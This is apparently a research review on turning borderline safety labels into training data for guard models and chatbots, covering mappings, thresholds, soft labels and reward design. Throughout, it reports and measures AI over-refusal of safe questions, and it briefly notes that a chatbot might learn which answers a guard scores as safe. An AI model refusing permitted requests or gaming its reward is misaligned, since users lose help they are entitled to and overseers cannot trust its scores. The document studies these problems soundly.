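A common fix for the effect of option order is to reverse the list for a random half of the texts. This balances the effect in the averages, but each label still depends on the order the model was given. For training data, it is better to have the model label each text in both orders and send a person the texts whose labels differ.

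Software such as *QSTN* (2025), which runs questionnaires on language models, can add or remove a middle option automatically. The team should check how each model labels borderline texts without that option, since one model may call most of them unsafe and another may call most of them safe.

A team can check whether a model is applying its policy by changing the policy's definitions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests LLM judges with altered definitions of safety, with no definition, and with an absurd one about ball sports. A team could write one policy that allows explanations of how poisons work and another that forbids them. If the model gives a question about how cyanide works the same label under both, it is probably following a standard from its own training.

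Teams should compare models from different families separately for each type of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), every judge called fewer than 10% of the violent queries safe, but one was an outlier on another category. The best model can also change with the prompt and scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten in four toxicity designs and ninth in two others, so a team should choose the model and the scheme together.

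A model can pass all these tests and still make the same mistakes every time, so the team also needs labels from experts who haven't seen the model's answers. The team should count missed harms and false alarms separately, because they can cancel out in the total. One of Kotte's models labeled 43.0% of tweets as hate speech, which matched the true share, but it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the others.

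## Turning borderline labels into training data

A guard with two outputs can't predict a third label, so before training, a team has to count borderline items as unsafe (strict mapping), count them as safe (permissive mapping) or drop them. With a slightly more complicated guard, the team can also keep "borderline" as a third class or train on the whole distribution of ratings, such as 60% safe and 40% unsafe.

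### What the guard learns from each treatment

Suppose raters label prompts like the cyanide question "safe" 30% of the time, "borderline" 50% and "unsafe" 20%. For prompts asking for a bomb recipe, the shares are 1%, 4% and 95%. A well-trained guard estimates how often prompts of each kind carry the "unsafe" label in its training data.

| Treatment of borderline labels | Probability of "unsafe", cyanide question | Probability of "unsafe", bomb recipe |
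|---|---|---|
| Strict mapping | 70% | 99% |
| Permissive mapping | 20% | 95% |
| Dropped | 40% | 99% |

All three guards block the bomb recipe at the usual threshold of 0.5, but only the strict one blocks the cyanide question. Dropping the borderline labels also affects how a guard treats the cyanide question, because the guard still has to give a verdict and learns it from the half of the labels that were not borderline.

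A guard model trained with "borderline" as a third class learns the share of each of the three labels, so an operator can work out any row of the table later. Training on the distribution of annotators' ratings gives similar information, but it uses every rating of an item instead of only the winning label.

Teams also drop items when two sources of labels conflict. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model from Alibaba, combined many public datasets and used language models to relabel them under a single policy. About 10% of the examples switched between safe and unsafe, and the team removed some of these. This keeps contradictory labels out of the training data, but it probably also removes many of the examples closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

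The choice of mapping can also affect later labeling steps. Raters of the Aegis 2.0 data labeled whole conversations. If a conversation counted as safe, its chatbot response did too, but if it counted as unsafe, three language models judged the response separately, since it might have been a refusal. Ghosh and colleagues used permissive mapping in all their Aegis 2.0 experiments and left the strict version for future work. The response in a "Needs Caution" conversation therefore apparently became "safe" without a separate check.

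### How the mapping changes the score

The test set for the first Aegis dataset has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 labeled "Needs Caution". A useless guard that calls everything unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe items, π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π).

| Treatment of the 148 items | Share unsafe | F1 for calling everything unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Strict mapping | 66% | 0.79 |
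| Permissive mapping | 53% | 0.70 |
| Dropped | 61% | 0.76 |

A guard with an F1 of 0.75 would score higher than the useless guard under permissive mapping but lower under strict mapping, so F1 scores from different mappings aren't comparable, even on the same texts.

### Two guards trained on opposite mappings

For the first Aegis paper, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard twice on 11,000 examples with the same settings, once using strict mapping and once using permissive mapping.

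| Test set | F1, strict | F1, permissive | AUPRC, strict | AUPRC, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.703 |
| Aegis | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

F1 differs by up to 0.09 between the two guards, while AUPRC, which depends only on ranking, hardly differs. The guards therefore seem to rank the texts about equally well and to differ mainly in how high their scores are. If so, an operator could make one guard behave much like the other by moving its decision threshold. But two guards with the same AUPRC can make different mistakes, and the paper doesn't report F1 at any tuned threshold.

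The original Llama Guard points the same way. Its AUPRC on the Aegis test was already 0.930, but its F1 was only 0.62. Fine-tuning with strict mapping raised F1 by 0.23 and AUPRC by 0.011, so most of the improvement in F1 may have come from higher scores rather than a better ranking. (The original model also worked from Meta's policy instead of NVIDIA's.)

The Aegis row is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how the team scored the 148 borderline test items. If each guard was scored under its own mapping, both did 0.06 better than calling everything unsafe, and the gap between them doesn't show which is better. If both were scored under strict mapping, the permissive guard's 0.76 is worse than calling everything unsafe. Under strict mapping, even a permissive guard that followed its own mapping perfectly would miss all 148 borderline items and get an F1 of 0.90. The identical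 AUPRCs make it more likely that both guards were scored on the same labels, because changing the mapping changes the share of unsafe items, which usually changes AUPRC.

Han, Rao and colleagues, who built WildGuard, later tested both guards on prompts and found a much smaller gap on Aegis, where the strict guard had an F1 of 0.85 and the permissive one 0.83. The permissive guard still did better on OpenAI Moderation (0.75 against 0.68) and ToxicChat (0.73 against 0.70). Both averaged 0.80 across five public test sets, so an operator who looked only at that average would conclude that the mapping made no difference. On the team's own test set, however, the strict guard led by 0.79 to 0.72, mostly because it did better on disguised harmful requests.

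### Class balance and log-odds

Adding examples of one class also moves a guard's scores. By Bayes' rule, a well-calibrated guard's estimate has two parts:

log[P(unsafe) / P(safe)] = log(unsafe examples / safe examples) + evidence from the text

The left side is the log-odds that the text is unsafe. If a team doubles the number of safe examples, the first term on the right falls by log 2, or 0.69, which halves the odds for every text. A text with a probability of 0.60 has odds of 1.5. Halving the odds to 0.75 lowers the probability to 0.43, so the verdict at a threshold of 0.5 changes from unsafe to safe. A text with a probability of 0.98 only drops to 0.96.

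Doubling the safe examples therefore has the same effect on verdicts as leaving the data unchanged and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. This assumes that the extra examples resemble the safe ones already there. If a team adds only toxicology homework, the guard will also learn something new about toxicology.

Changing how borderline labels are mapped is more selective than changing the class balance. In the earlier example, switching from strict to permissive mapping lowers the cyanide question's probability of being unsafe from 70% to 20%. Doubling the safe examples under strict mapping would lower it only to 54%, and would also halve the odds for prompts that no rater called borderline.

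### How Qwen3Guard got its "controversial" label

The Qwen team had few examples of controversial content, whether from people or from models, so it used the effect of class balance to create more. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the procedure:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two guards on half A, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples.
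3. Have both guards label half B, and mark an item "controversial" if they disagree.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to clean up the labels.

The report calls the guard trained with extra safe examples "Strict" and the other one "Loose". These names are probably swapped, because according to both the report's earlier finding and the log-odds formula, extra safe examples make a guard more permissive. The mistake wouldn't affect the controversial labels, since the two guards disagree on the same items either way, but it would mislead anyone who copied the recipe to build a strict guard.

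The log-odds formula also shows that the label marks texts near a balanced guard's decision threshold. If one guard trains with twice the safe examples of a balanced set and the other with twice the unsafe examples, they will disagree about texts that a balanced guard would give a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 of being unsafe. The report doesn't give the final ratios, which the team chose using a validation set, but other ratios would only change the width of this band.

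"Controversial" therefore means that a guard trained on safe-or-unsafe labels is unsure, not that a rater judged something borderline. A rater can be certain that a mild insult is borderline. But if the original labels consistently mark mild insults as safe, both guards will learn to do the same and won't disagree about them. A harmless prompt in unusual slang, however, might divide the guards because they have seen little like it. The procedure also collects no judgments about contexts or applications, although the Qwen team's definition of "controversial" depends on them.

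### Does the third label improve the guard?

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter guard with and without the controversial label. With the label, the guard can run in a strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or a permissive one. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for prompts. The last column is the average across all seven prompt test sets.

| Version | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Average of seven |
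|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controversial label | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| Strict mode | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| Permissive mode | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 85.1 |
| Better mode for each test set | 80.9 | 80.2 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

Changing the mode moves the score by about 15 points on ToxicChat and Aegis, because ToxicChat's labels are lenient and Aegis's are strict. But neither mode beats the ordinary guard on average. The average improves only if the better mode is chosen separately for each test set, which is how the team calculated the headline averages for its finished guards. The reported average for its 8-billion-parameter guard is 90.0 on prompts. With one mode throughout, it would average 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (permissive), slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival with only one mode.

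The third label does a little better on responses. Strict mode averages 83.1, compared with 82.2 without the label, but most of that gain comes from a single test set of models' written reasoning.

Choosing the mode by test set is defensible, because a real operator would pick the mode that suits its policy, and averaging in a mode that nobody would use understates how well the guard works. But the team chose modes by looking at the test scores and did not give the rival guards the same advantage. It would be fairer to choose the mode from each test set's written policy or a separate validation sample, and to adjust the rivals' thresholds in the same way.

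*YuFeng-XGuard* retested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen guard with each mode fixed. Over ten prompt test sets, the guard averaged 77.7 in strict mode and 78.1 in permissive mode. On Aegis, it scored 88.7 in strict mode and 81.8 in permissive mode, while the Qwen team had reported 91.4 and 76.0. The gap between the modes shrank from 15 points to 7 on nominally the same test. This might be because the two teams handled the borderline test items differently, but neither describes its handling in enough detail to tell.

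### Would a tuned threshold do as well?

If "controversial" means a middling probability of being unsafe, an ordinary guard with two thresholds should be able to reproduce it. For example, the operator could count scores below 0.33 as safe, scores above 0.67 as unsafe and everything in between as controversial. The Qwen team didn't test this. Its ablation compared a guard with the label, which had two settings, to a guard without the label, which had only one.

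Adjusting the threshold on a single score can't always replace a third class. Suppose raters split evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on one prompt, while on another 10% say "safe", 80% "borderline" and 10% "unsafe". Strict mapping counts borderline as unsafe, so the second prompt is more likely to be labeled unsafe (90% against 50%). Permissive mapping counts borderline as safe, so the second prompt is less likely to be labeled unsafe (10% against 50%). A single score can't rank the two prompts in both orders, so no threshold can match both mappings. The nearly equal AUPRCs of the two Aegis guards suggest that such reversals aren't common enough to matter much there, at least for average scores.

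*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on tuned thresholds. Its test set has five levels of severity and three standards. The strict standard allows only benign content, the moderate one also allows the next level, and the loose one allows everything below "high". The team tuned each guard's threshold separately for each standard on validation data. These are F1 scores out of 100 for prompts.

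| Guard | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything unsafe | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard, trained on severity scores | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

LlamaGuard3's strict score equals the score it would get by labeling everything unsafe, so tuning probably didn't produce anything better. The same is true of WildGuard's scores on responses under two of the standards.

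Much of the drop in Qwen3Guard's score from the strict to the loose standard, which Ding and colleagues describe as brittleness, could come from class balance. Half of the items are unsafe under the strict standard and only a quarter under the loose one. If a guard caught 83% of unsafe items and wrongly blocked 17% of safe ones under both standards, its F1 would still fall from 83 to 71. Comparing guards under the same standard avoids this problem, and FlexGuard leads by 11 points under the loose one.

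FlexGuard gives each text a score from 0 to 100. To create the training scores, a language model rated each text using a written rubric for each type of harm. The team then rescaled the ratings to match the original dataset's labels, so that safe texts scored between 0 and 40 and unsafe ones between 40 and 100. A rating of 50 became 20 for a safe text and 70 for an unsafe one. Some of the texts came from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, whose published labels use a permissive mapping that counts "Needs Caution" as safe, so the training scores for those texts are probably 40 or below.

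The severity scores seem to matter more than the continuous scale. The same base model averaged 64.3 on prompts when the team fine-tuned it on safe-or-unsafe labels and tuned its thresholds. Training it on random scores that depended only on the binary label barely changed the average (64.6), but training it on the adjusted rubric scores raised it to 77.9. Reinforcement learning brought the full system to 81.8. Written severity levels also made tuning less important, since the full system still averaged 80.3 with thresholds taken from the rubric (20, 40 and 60).

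This is evidence against relying on a binary guard and a tuned threshold, but the comparison is tilted in FlexGuard's favor. FlexGuard's training followed the same rubrics that defined the correct answers in the test. A language model also suggested the test labels before people checked them. Its reported agreement with people is identical to that of the model that scored the training data (69.9% on prompts and 63.2% on responses), which suggests they are the same model. The binary version was also weak for a binary guard, since Qwen3Guard averaged 75.1 with tuned thresholds. Even that may understate Qwen3Guard's performance, because the team's formula for its score uses only the "safe" and "unsafe" outputs and leaves out "controversial".

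Thresholds are also hard to tune when a guard is overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by a number chosen on validation data. Dividing by 3, for example, turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.82. The probabilities become better calibrated, but the texts stay in the same order and on the same side of 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct a guard that ranks borderline texts badly.

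Operators may want to be strict about some harms and lenient about others. *YuFeng-XGuard* describes a guard that lets them set a separate threshold for each type of harm, although its experiments used a single threshold for all types. The guard compares only the most likely type with its threshold, so it can miss harmful texts that fit several types. If it assigns a text 40% to violence, 40% to weapons and 20% to safe, a threshold of 50% lets the text through even though the total probability of harm is 80%. Adding the probabilities of the harmful types before applying a threshold would avoid this.

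### Training on the distribution of ratings

A team with several ratings per item doesn't have to choose a single label at all. If three of five raters say "safe" and two say "unsafe", the training target can be 60% safe and 40% unsafe, which researchers call a soft label. The guard then minimizes

loss = −Σ qₖ log pₖ

where qₖ is the share of raters who chose label k and pₖ is the guard's probability for that label. With this target, the loss is lowest when the guard also gives 60% and 40%. With a majority label, it is lowest at 100% and 0%, just as it would be for an item on which all five raters agreed.

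In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps when classifying the severity of cyberbullying. Five raters labeled each Instagram comment, and all five chose the same severity for only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments in the main study. The team compared models that differed only in their training target. Models with similar accuracy against the majority label could differ greatly in how well they matched the spread of ratings, so checking accuracy alone won't reveal a poor match.

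Calibrating a model trained on majority labels gave most of the improvement on three datasets, which covered severity, abuse and irony. Retraining on the label distributions added a little more.

Majority voting pushes the share of unsafe labels toward 0% or 100% but keeps prompts in the same order, so a later adjustment can largely undo it. If 30% of all raters would call one kind of prompt unsafe, a majority of three raters will do so about 22% of the time. For a kind that 10% would call unsafe, the figure is only 3%. Dividing the log-odds by 1.5 turns 22% back into 30% and 3% into 9%. This matters for an operator with a low threshold, such as 0.25. A guard trained on majority labels would let the first kind of prompt through, while a calibrated one would block it.

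Calibration still needs some items with several ratings each, to show what the right spread is. Label smoothing, an alternative that needs no extra ratings, moves a small fixed share of the probability from the majority label to the others. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that earlier studies of soft labels didn't compare them systematically with smoothing, so they can't show how much of the benefit required the extra ratings. However, smoothing applies the same rule to every item. It makes a guard less confident about both a bomb recipe and the cyanide question, although people disagree only about the cyanide question.

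Whether the distribution of rater labels is the right training target depends on why raters disagree. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that it is the right target whenever the data are ambiguous. That suits a descriptive scheme, which asks raters for their own views. Under a prescriptive scheme, which asks raters to apply a policy, two of five raters may label an item unsafe only because they missed a rule. A target of 40% unsafe would then train the guard model to give an uncertain score where the policy has a clear answer.

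Bisharat and colleagues gave their raters a rubric with examples, so they argue that the raters' disagreement reflects the subjectivity of the task. But the rubric may not have been detailed enough. Agreement on severity was very low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19), while Röttger and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.78 on a simpler question after giving raters detailed guidelines. For a guard that enforces a policy, it makes sense to have experts settle the disagreements that the policy can settle, and to use label distributions only for the rest.

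Ratings from language models are a poor substitute for human ones here. Oesterling and colleagues found that any two of the models they compared disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and cite earlier work in which people disagreed more than models did. A distribution of model votes would therefore probably make contested prompts look more settled than they are.

Even an accurate label distribution doesn't show which raters disagreed with each other. On a dataset of ironic and non-ironic texts that recorded raters' gender, Bisharat and colleagues found that predicting the distribution matched both men's and women's judgments better than predicting the majority label did. The gap between how well the model matched the two groups stayed the same, because the model predicts one distribution per text and can't weight the groups differently. An operator whose users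 differ from the raters would have the same problem, and would need ratings from its own users to measure it.

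## How labels affect refusals

A borderline label can lead to a refusal in three ways. A guard model can block a request or an answer without any change to the chatbot. Developers can fine-tune the chatbot on examples of refusals, which it learns to imitate. Or they can use a guard model's outputs as the reward in reinforcement learning.

| Route | Where a borderline label enters | How to change the result later |
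|---|---|---|
| A guard blocks text | The mapping or threshold turns it into "block" or "allow" | Change the setting |
| The chatbot imitates refusals | The team pairs a borderline prompt with a refusal, an answer or something in between, or drops it | Change the examples and train again |
| A guard supplies the reward | The reward formula turns a borderline response into a number | Change the formula and train again |

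A guard can also stop an answer halfway. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a version of its guard that judges a response token by token (a token is a word or part of one) while the chatbot is still writing. To find where a training response went wrong, the Qwen team had several models continue it from each token. They looked for the first token after which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and a second model had to agree that the text so far was unsafe. "Controversial" therefore counts the same as "unsafe" in locating that token, although the operator can still choose not to interrupt controversial text. If the operator does interrupt it, a user who asks how cyanide works might see only two sentences about cells before the answer stops.

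### Counting partial refusals

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) sorts models' responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, a separate category for responses that fall between the other two. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. When asked how to kill time at an airport, one model first declined to suggest anything harmful and then listed ways to pass the time, which is a partial refusal.

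Two people labeled each response, and they agreed on 94% to 98% of them, depending on the model. A middle category can evidently work well when it describes something visible in the text, although these raters also wrote the definitions.

The refusal rate depends heavily on how one counts partial refusals. The table shows results for Llama 2 (2023) with and without Meta's original system prompt.

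| Way of counting refusals of safe questions | With instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| People, full refusals only | 38.0% | 14.0% |
| People, full and partial refusals | 59.6% | 29.6% |
| Software that looks for openings such as "I cannot" | 48.4% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4, full refusals only | 30.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4, full and partial refusals | 36.0% | 16.0% |

The responses in each column are the same, yet the rate with instructions ranges from 30% to 60%. GPT-4 found 14 partial refusals where people had found 54. The software also wrongly counted an answer about how to dispose of a dead hamster as a refusal, because the answer began by saying sorry about the hamster.

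Newer graders may be more accurate, but researchers still have to decide how to label partial refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used different rules for safe and harmful prompts. On a safe prompt, a response with any refusal or disclaimer counted as a refusal, even if the requested information followed. On a harmful prompt, any attempt to provide the information counted as compliance, even after an initial refusal. A partial refusal therefore counted against the model on both kinds of prompt. This is a reasonable way to penalize both faults, but the resulting rates aren't comparable with those of a study that counts only full refusals.

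The label "partial refusal" also covers responses that differ a lot in how useful they are to the user. One may give a needless warning and then a complete answer, while another leaves out the part the user needed. It would help to ask graders separately whether the response gave the user what they needed and whether it contained a refusal or warning.

### Deciding which refusals are mistakes

A test of over-refusal also needs labels showing which prompts a model should answer. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each one as five milder ones. They kept a rewritten prompt if at least two of three other models labeled it safe. This produced 80,000 prompts and a smaller set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. They identified refusals by matching key phrases for the full set and by using GPT-4 for the smaller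 one. On samples from six models, phrase matching gave refusal rates 0.2 to 5.5 percentage points lower than GPT-4 did. They report one refusal rate per model and don't count partial refusals separately.

Many of these prompts are borderline. One asks for misleading information about marginalized communities that the user "should be aware of". Whether a model should answer depends on the policy, but the benchmark counts a refusal as a mistake. Cui and colleagues tried a stricter model, Claude 3 Opus, as a judge but left it out because it labeled many prompts toxic. It agreed with one of the chosen judges on only 56% of prompts. A stricter panel would have removed some prompts, and cautious models would probably have looked less prone to over-refusal.

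Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts their judges accept are actually toxic. The share in the smaller set could be much higher, because that set includes only prompts that models refused, and models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts. If 80% of the toxic prompts and 2% of the safe ones were included (both rates are invented), toxic prompts would make up 42% of the smaller set. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller set may contain toxic or debatable prompts.

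Among 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the 1,000 supposedly safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). Mislabeled prompts might account for some of this correlation. The models also differed in many ways besides their safety training, so the correlation can't show what caused the refusals. Researchers have to change the training data to find the cause.

### The amount and mix of safety data

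In an early experiment, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of which paired a harmful request with a refusal. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the model's responses much less harmful. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe XSTest questions. Bianchi and colleagues suspected this happened because the training data contained too few harmless prompts that looked harmful.

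Experiments from 2026 on newer models found similar or larger effects. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. The model's refusal rate on safe XSTest questions rose from 2% to 74%, while its average rate of unsafe responses on broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. Most XSTest questions are not about politics, so labels for one type of harm can change how a model responds to others.

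Refusals seem to spread most readily to prompts that resemble the training prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful prompts written as jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safety training. An 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of harmless prompts written in a similar style rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. Its refusals of plain harmless prompts rose less, from 4.5% to 32–36%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers the explanation that training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others that it processes similarly, starting early in fine-tuning.

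If so, a refusal paired with a borderline prompt could do more damage than one paired with a clearly harmful prompt. The cyanide question, for example, is closer to ordinary chemistry homework than a request for a bomb recipe is. This is still an inference, because these studies did not compare the two kinds of refusal.

More safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) describes adding safety data while fine-tuning models on math problems. A small amount of data from NVIDIA's Aegis sharply reduced the success rate of attacks, but larger amounts sometimes raised it again. Safer models also generally refused more of the safe questions in XSTest.

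The usual remedy is to add harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with proper answers. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports a test that combined 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples meant to prevent over-refusal, and the best balance was 1,200 of each. Moving 100 borderline prompts from "answer" to "refuse" in that mix would change both counts, leaving 1,300 refusals and 1,100 answers.

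### The wording of the refusals

Models trained on data with the same labels can still differ in how often they refuse. Kim and Kim kept the harmful training requests the same and changed only the responses. In one version, the responses contained only a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". In another, they gave only a reason, such as that counterfeiting is illegal, and in a third they did both. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B refused safe XSTest questions after training on each version, counting partial refusals.

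| Safety examples | Refusal only | Refusal and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 61% | 29% |
| 512 | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 64% | 29% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 65% | 30% |

Using eight times as many examples raised over-refusal by 32 points with bare refusals but hardly changed it with reasons alone. None of these versions complied with more than 6% of the requests in either of two sets of harmful prompts, so reasons were about as effective as bare refusals at preventing harmful answers. The contrast was weaker in three other models, where over-refusal rose by 10 to 15 points with bare refusals and by 7 to 11 points with reasons alone.

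Kim and Kim also added the refusal sentence only to training responses whose prompts contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model's compliance with 50 harmless questions about shooting, such as shooting photos, fell from 88% to 72%. Its compliance also dropped for harmless questions about money, but barely changed for those about killing, stealing and drugs. Only about 51 of the 256 safety examples contained the refusal sentence. A few dozen labels can therefore change how a model treats a common word if the team turns each one into the same stock refusal.

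### Using a guard as the reward

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own responses, so the label goes to the response. In the experiment described earlier, the Qwen team compared two rewards on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The first depended on the guard's verdicts on both the model's written reasoning and its answer:

- r = 1 if the guard labels both "safe"
- r = 0 otherwise

A "controversial" verdict scored 0. Refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6% with written reasoning off and from 6.5% to 95.2% with it on.

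The second reward used a helpfulness score, h, from another model:

- r = min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- r = min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal
- r = h otherwise

This time, the trained model refused 5.3% of prompts with reasoning off and 6.2% with it on.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the "controversial" label, because the second reward also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals. The second reward may also have treated controversial responses differently, since its formula refers only to "unsafe" responses and it is unclear whether these include controversial ones.

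Suppose the guard labels 30% of the chatbot's answers to the cyanide question safe, 50% controversial and 20% unsafe. It always labels refusals safe, and every answer has a helpfulness score of 2.

| Reward | Answering, if "controversial" counts as unsafe | Answering, if it counts as safe | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Second | −6.4 | −0.4 | −5 |

Under the first reward, refusing earns more whichever mapping the team uses, though a permissive mapping would have weakened the incentive to refuse. Under the second reward, the mapping determines whether answering or refusing earns more. The borderline label may therefore matter more in a well-designed reward than in the crude one. In practice, the chatbot could also learn which kinds of answers the guard classifies as safe, and there would be more of these under a permissive mapping.

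The refusal rates don't measure over-refusal, because the test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones. A model that refused every harmful prompt and answered every benign one would have a refusal rate of 90.5%. If the 96.6% under the first reward covers the whole set, the model refused about 2,135 prompts, including at least 135 of the benign ones (64%), so the first reward did cause over-refusal. The 5.3% under the second reward amounts to about 117 refusals, which could include anywhere from none of the benign prompts to more than half of them.

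The team also trained the chatbot only on prompts from harmful categories. With no benign requests in training, the first reward would not have trained it to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, even with a perfect guard.

The safety results also depend on the judge. With reasoning off, two judges rated 99.7% and 100% of responses safe after training with the first reward. After training with the second, one judge rated 98.1% safe and the other 86.5%. Nearly everyone can agree that a refusal is safe, but when a model gives careful partial answers, its safety score depends on what each judge counts as safe.

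### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training, published in August 2025 and used for GPT-5, explicitly aims for careful partial answers. Yuan and colleagues describe fine-tuning the model to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. For restricted topics, it gives general information, such as a broad overview of how car thieves work, without practical details. If it can't safely give even a partial answer, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

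When the reinforcement learning reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, the safety score for a borderline violation has the same effect as a mapping. If a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, and a polite refusal scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, the answer gets a higher reward only if its safety score is above 0.44. Scoring every borderline answer 0 for safety would teach the model to refuse, and scoring them all 1 would teach it to answer.

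Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison, they trained two models that differed only in the safety method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many other ways. A model graded the responses and sorted the prompts by apparent intent, using "dual-use" for requests that could be legitimate or harmful.

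| Intent | Safety, controlled comparison | Helpfulness of safe responses, controlled comparison | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher on a scale from 1 to 4 | 10 points higher |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were also less harmful than o3's. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

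On malicious prompts, a flat refusal scored 1 for helpfulness, general safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model could gain a point or two just by refusing more constructively. The large gain in helpfulness on these prompts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave users more of what they asked for. The main results don't include a refusal rate, so they can't be compared with the Qwen figures.

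Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic grades. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts related to illegal behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They chose from four safety ratings, including "borderline unsafe" and "borderline safe", and the team counted the latter as safe. In the controlled comparison, reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

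With this method, less depends on whether a rater calls a prompt borderline. If the policy specifies which details an answer may contain, raters don't have to settle whether the cyanide question is safe. Labels on responses may also be easier to agree on. The Qwen team found that safety datasets differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label responses. They suggest that borderline prompts are labeled safe in some datasets, on the assumption that the model will answer carefully, and unsafe in others, so that they are blocked before the model answers.

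Teams still need labels on prompts. A guard that screens requests has only the prompt to judge, and researchers can't measure over-refusal without knowing which prompts deserve an answer. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should also refuse anyone who states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information is harmless. But mistakes in prompt labels can distort the results. Yuan and colleagues say their intent classifier calls some arguably dual-use prompts malicious, so part of the gain on "malicious" prompts may come from requests that deserved some help.

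### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed the question put to raters. *Annotation Sensitivity* did, but it measured the effect only on classifiers. To test how label schemes affect refusals, researchers would have to give the same prompts to raters under randomly assigned label schemes, train a chatbot on each set of labels and measure its refusals.

Researchers could compare a forced choice, a scheme with a borderline category, and separate questions about severity and confidence. Each scheme would need several independent groups of raters, because training many chatbots on one group's labels would show how much training varies but not how much the labels vary between groups. With five groups per scheme, and both strict and permissive mappings for the two schemes that record borderline cases, there would be 25 training sets, or 75 training runs if each set were used three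 times. This is feasible with small models, since Kim and Kim's main experiments used only 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones.

The researchers should write a refusal and an answer for every prompt in advance, so that the label only determines which one is used. If they wrote new responses for each scheme, differences in wording could affect refusals. For reinforcement learning, they would train a guard on each set of labels and use each guard in the same reward formula.

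The test would need clearly safe, borderline and clearly harmful prompts, with separate results for each. People who don't know which scheme produced a response would label it as an answer, a partial refusal or a full refusal. XSTest's 250 safe questions would probably be too few, because if two models each refuse about 10% of such questions in the long run, their measured rates could easily differ by two or three percentage points by chance.

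A second set of training runs should use the same number of refusals for every scheme. If the differences between schemes then disappeared, a team could correct for its label scheme by rebalancing the training data. If they remained, the scheme would be changing which prompts the chatbot learns to refuse, and the team would have to change the question it asks raters.
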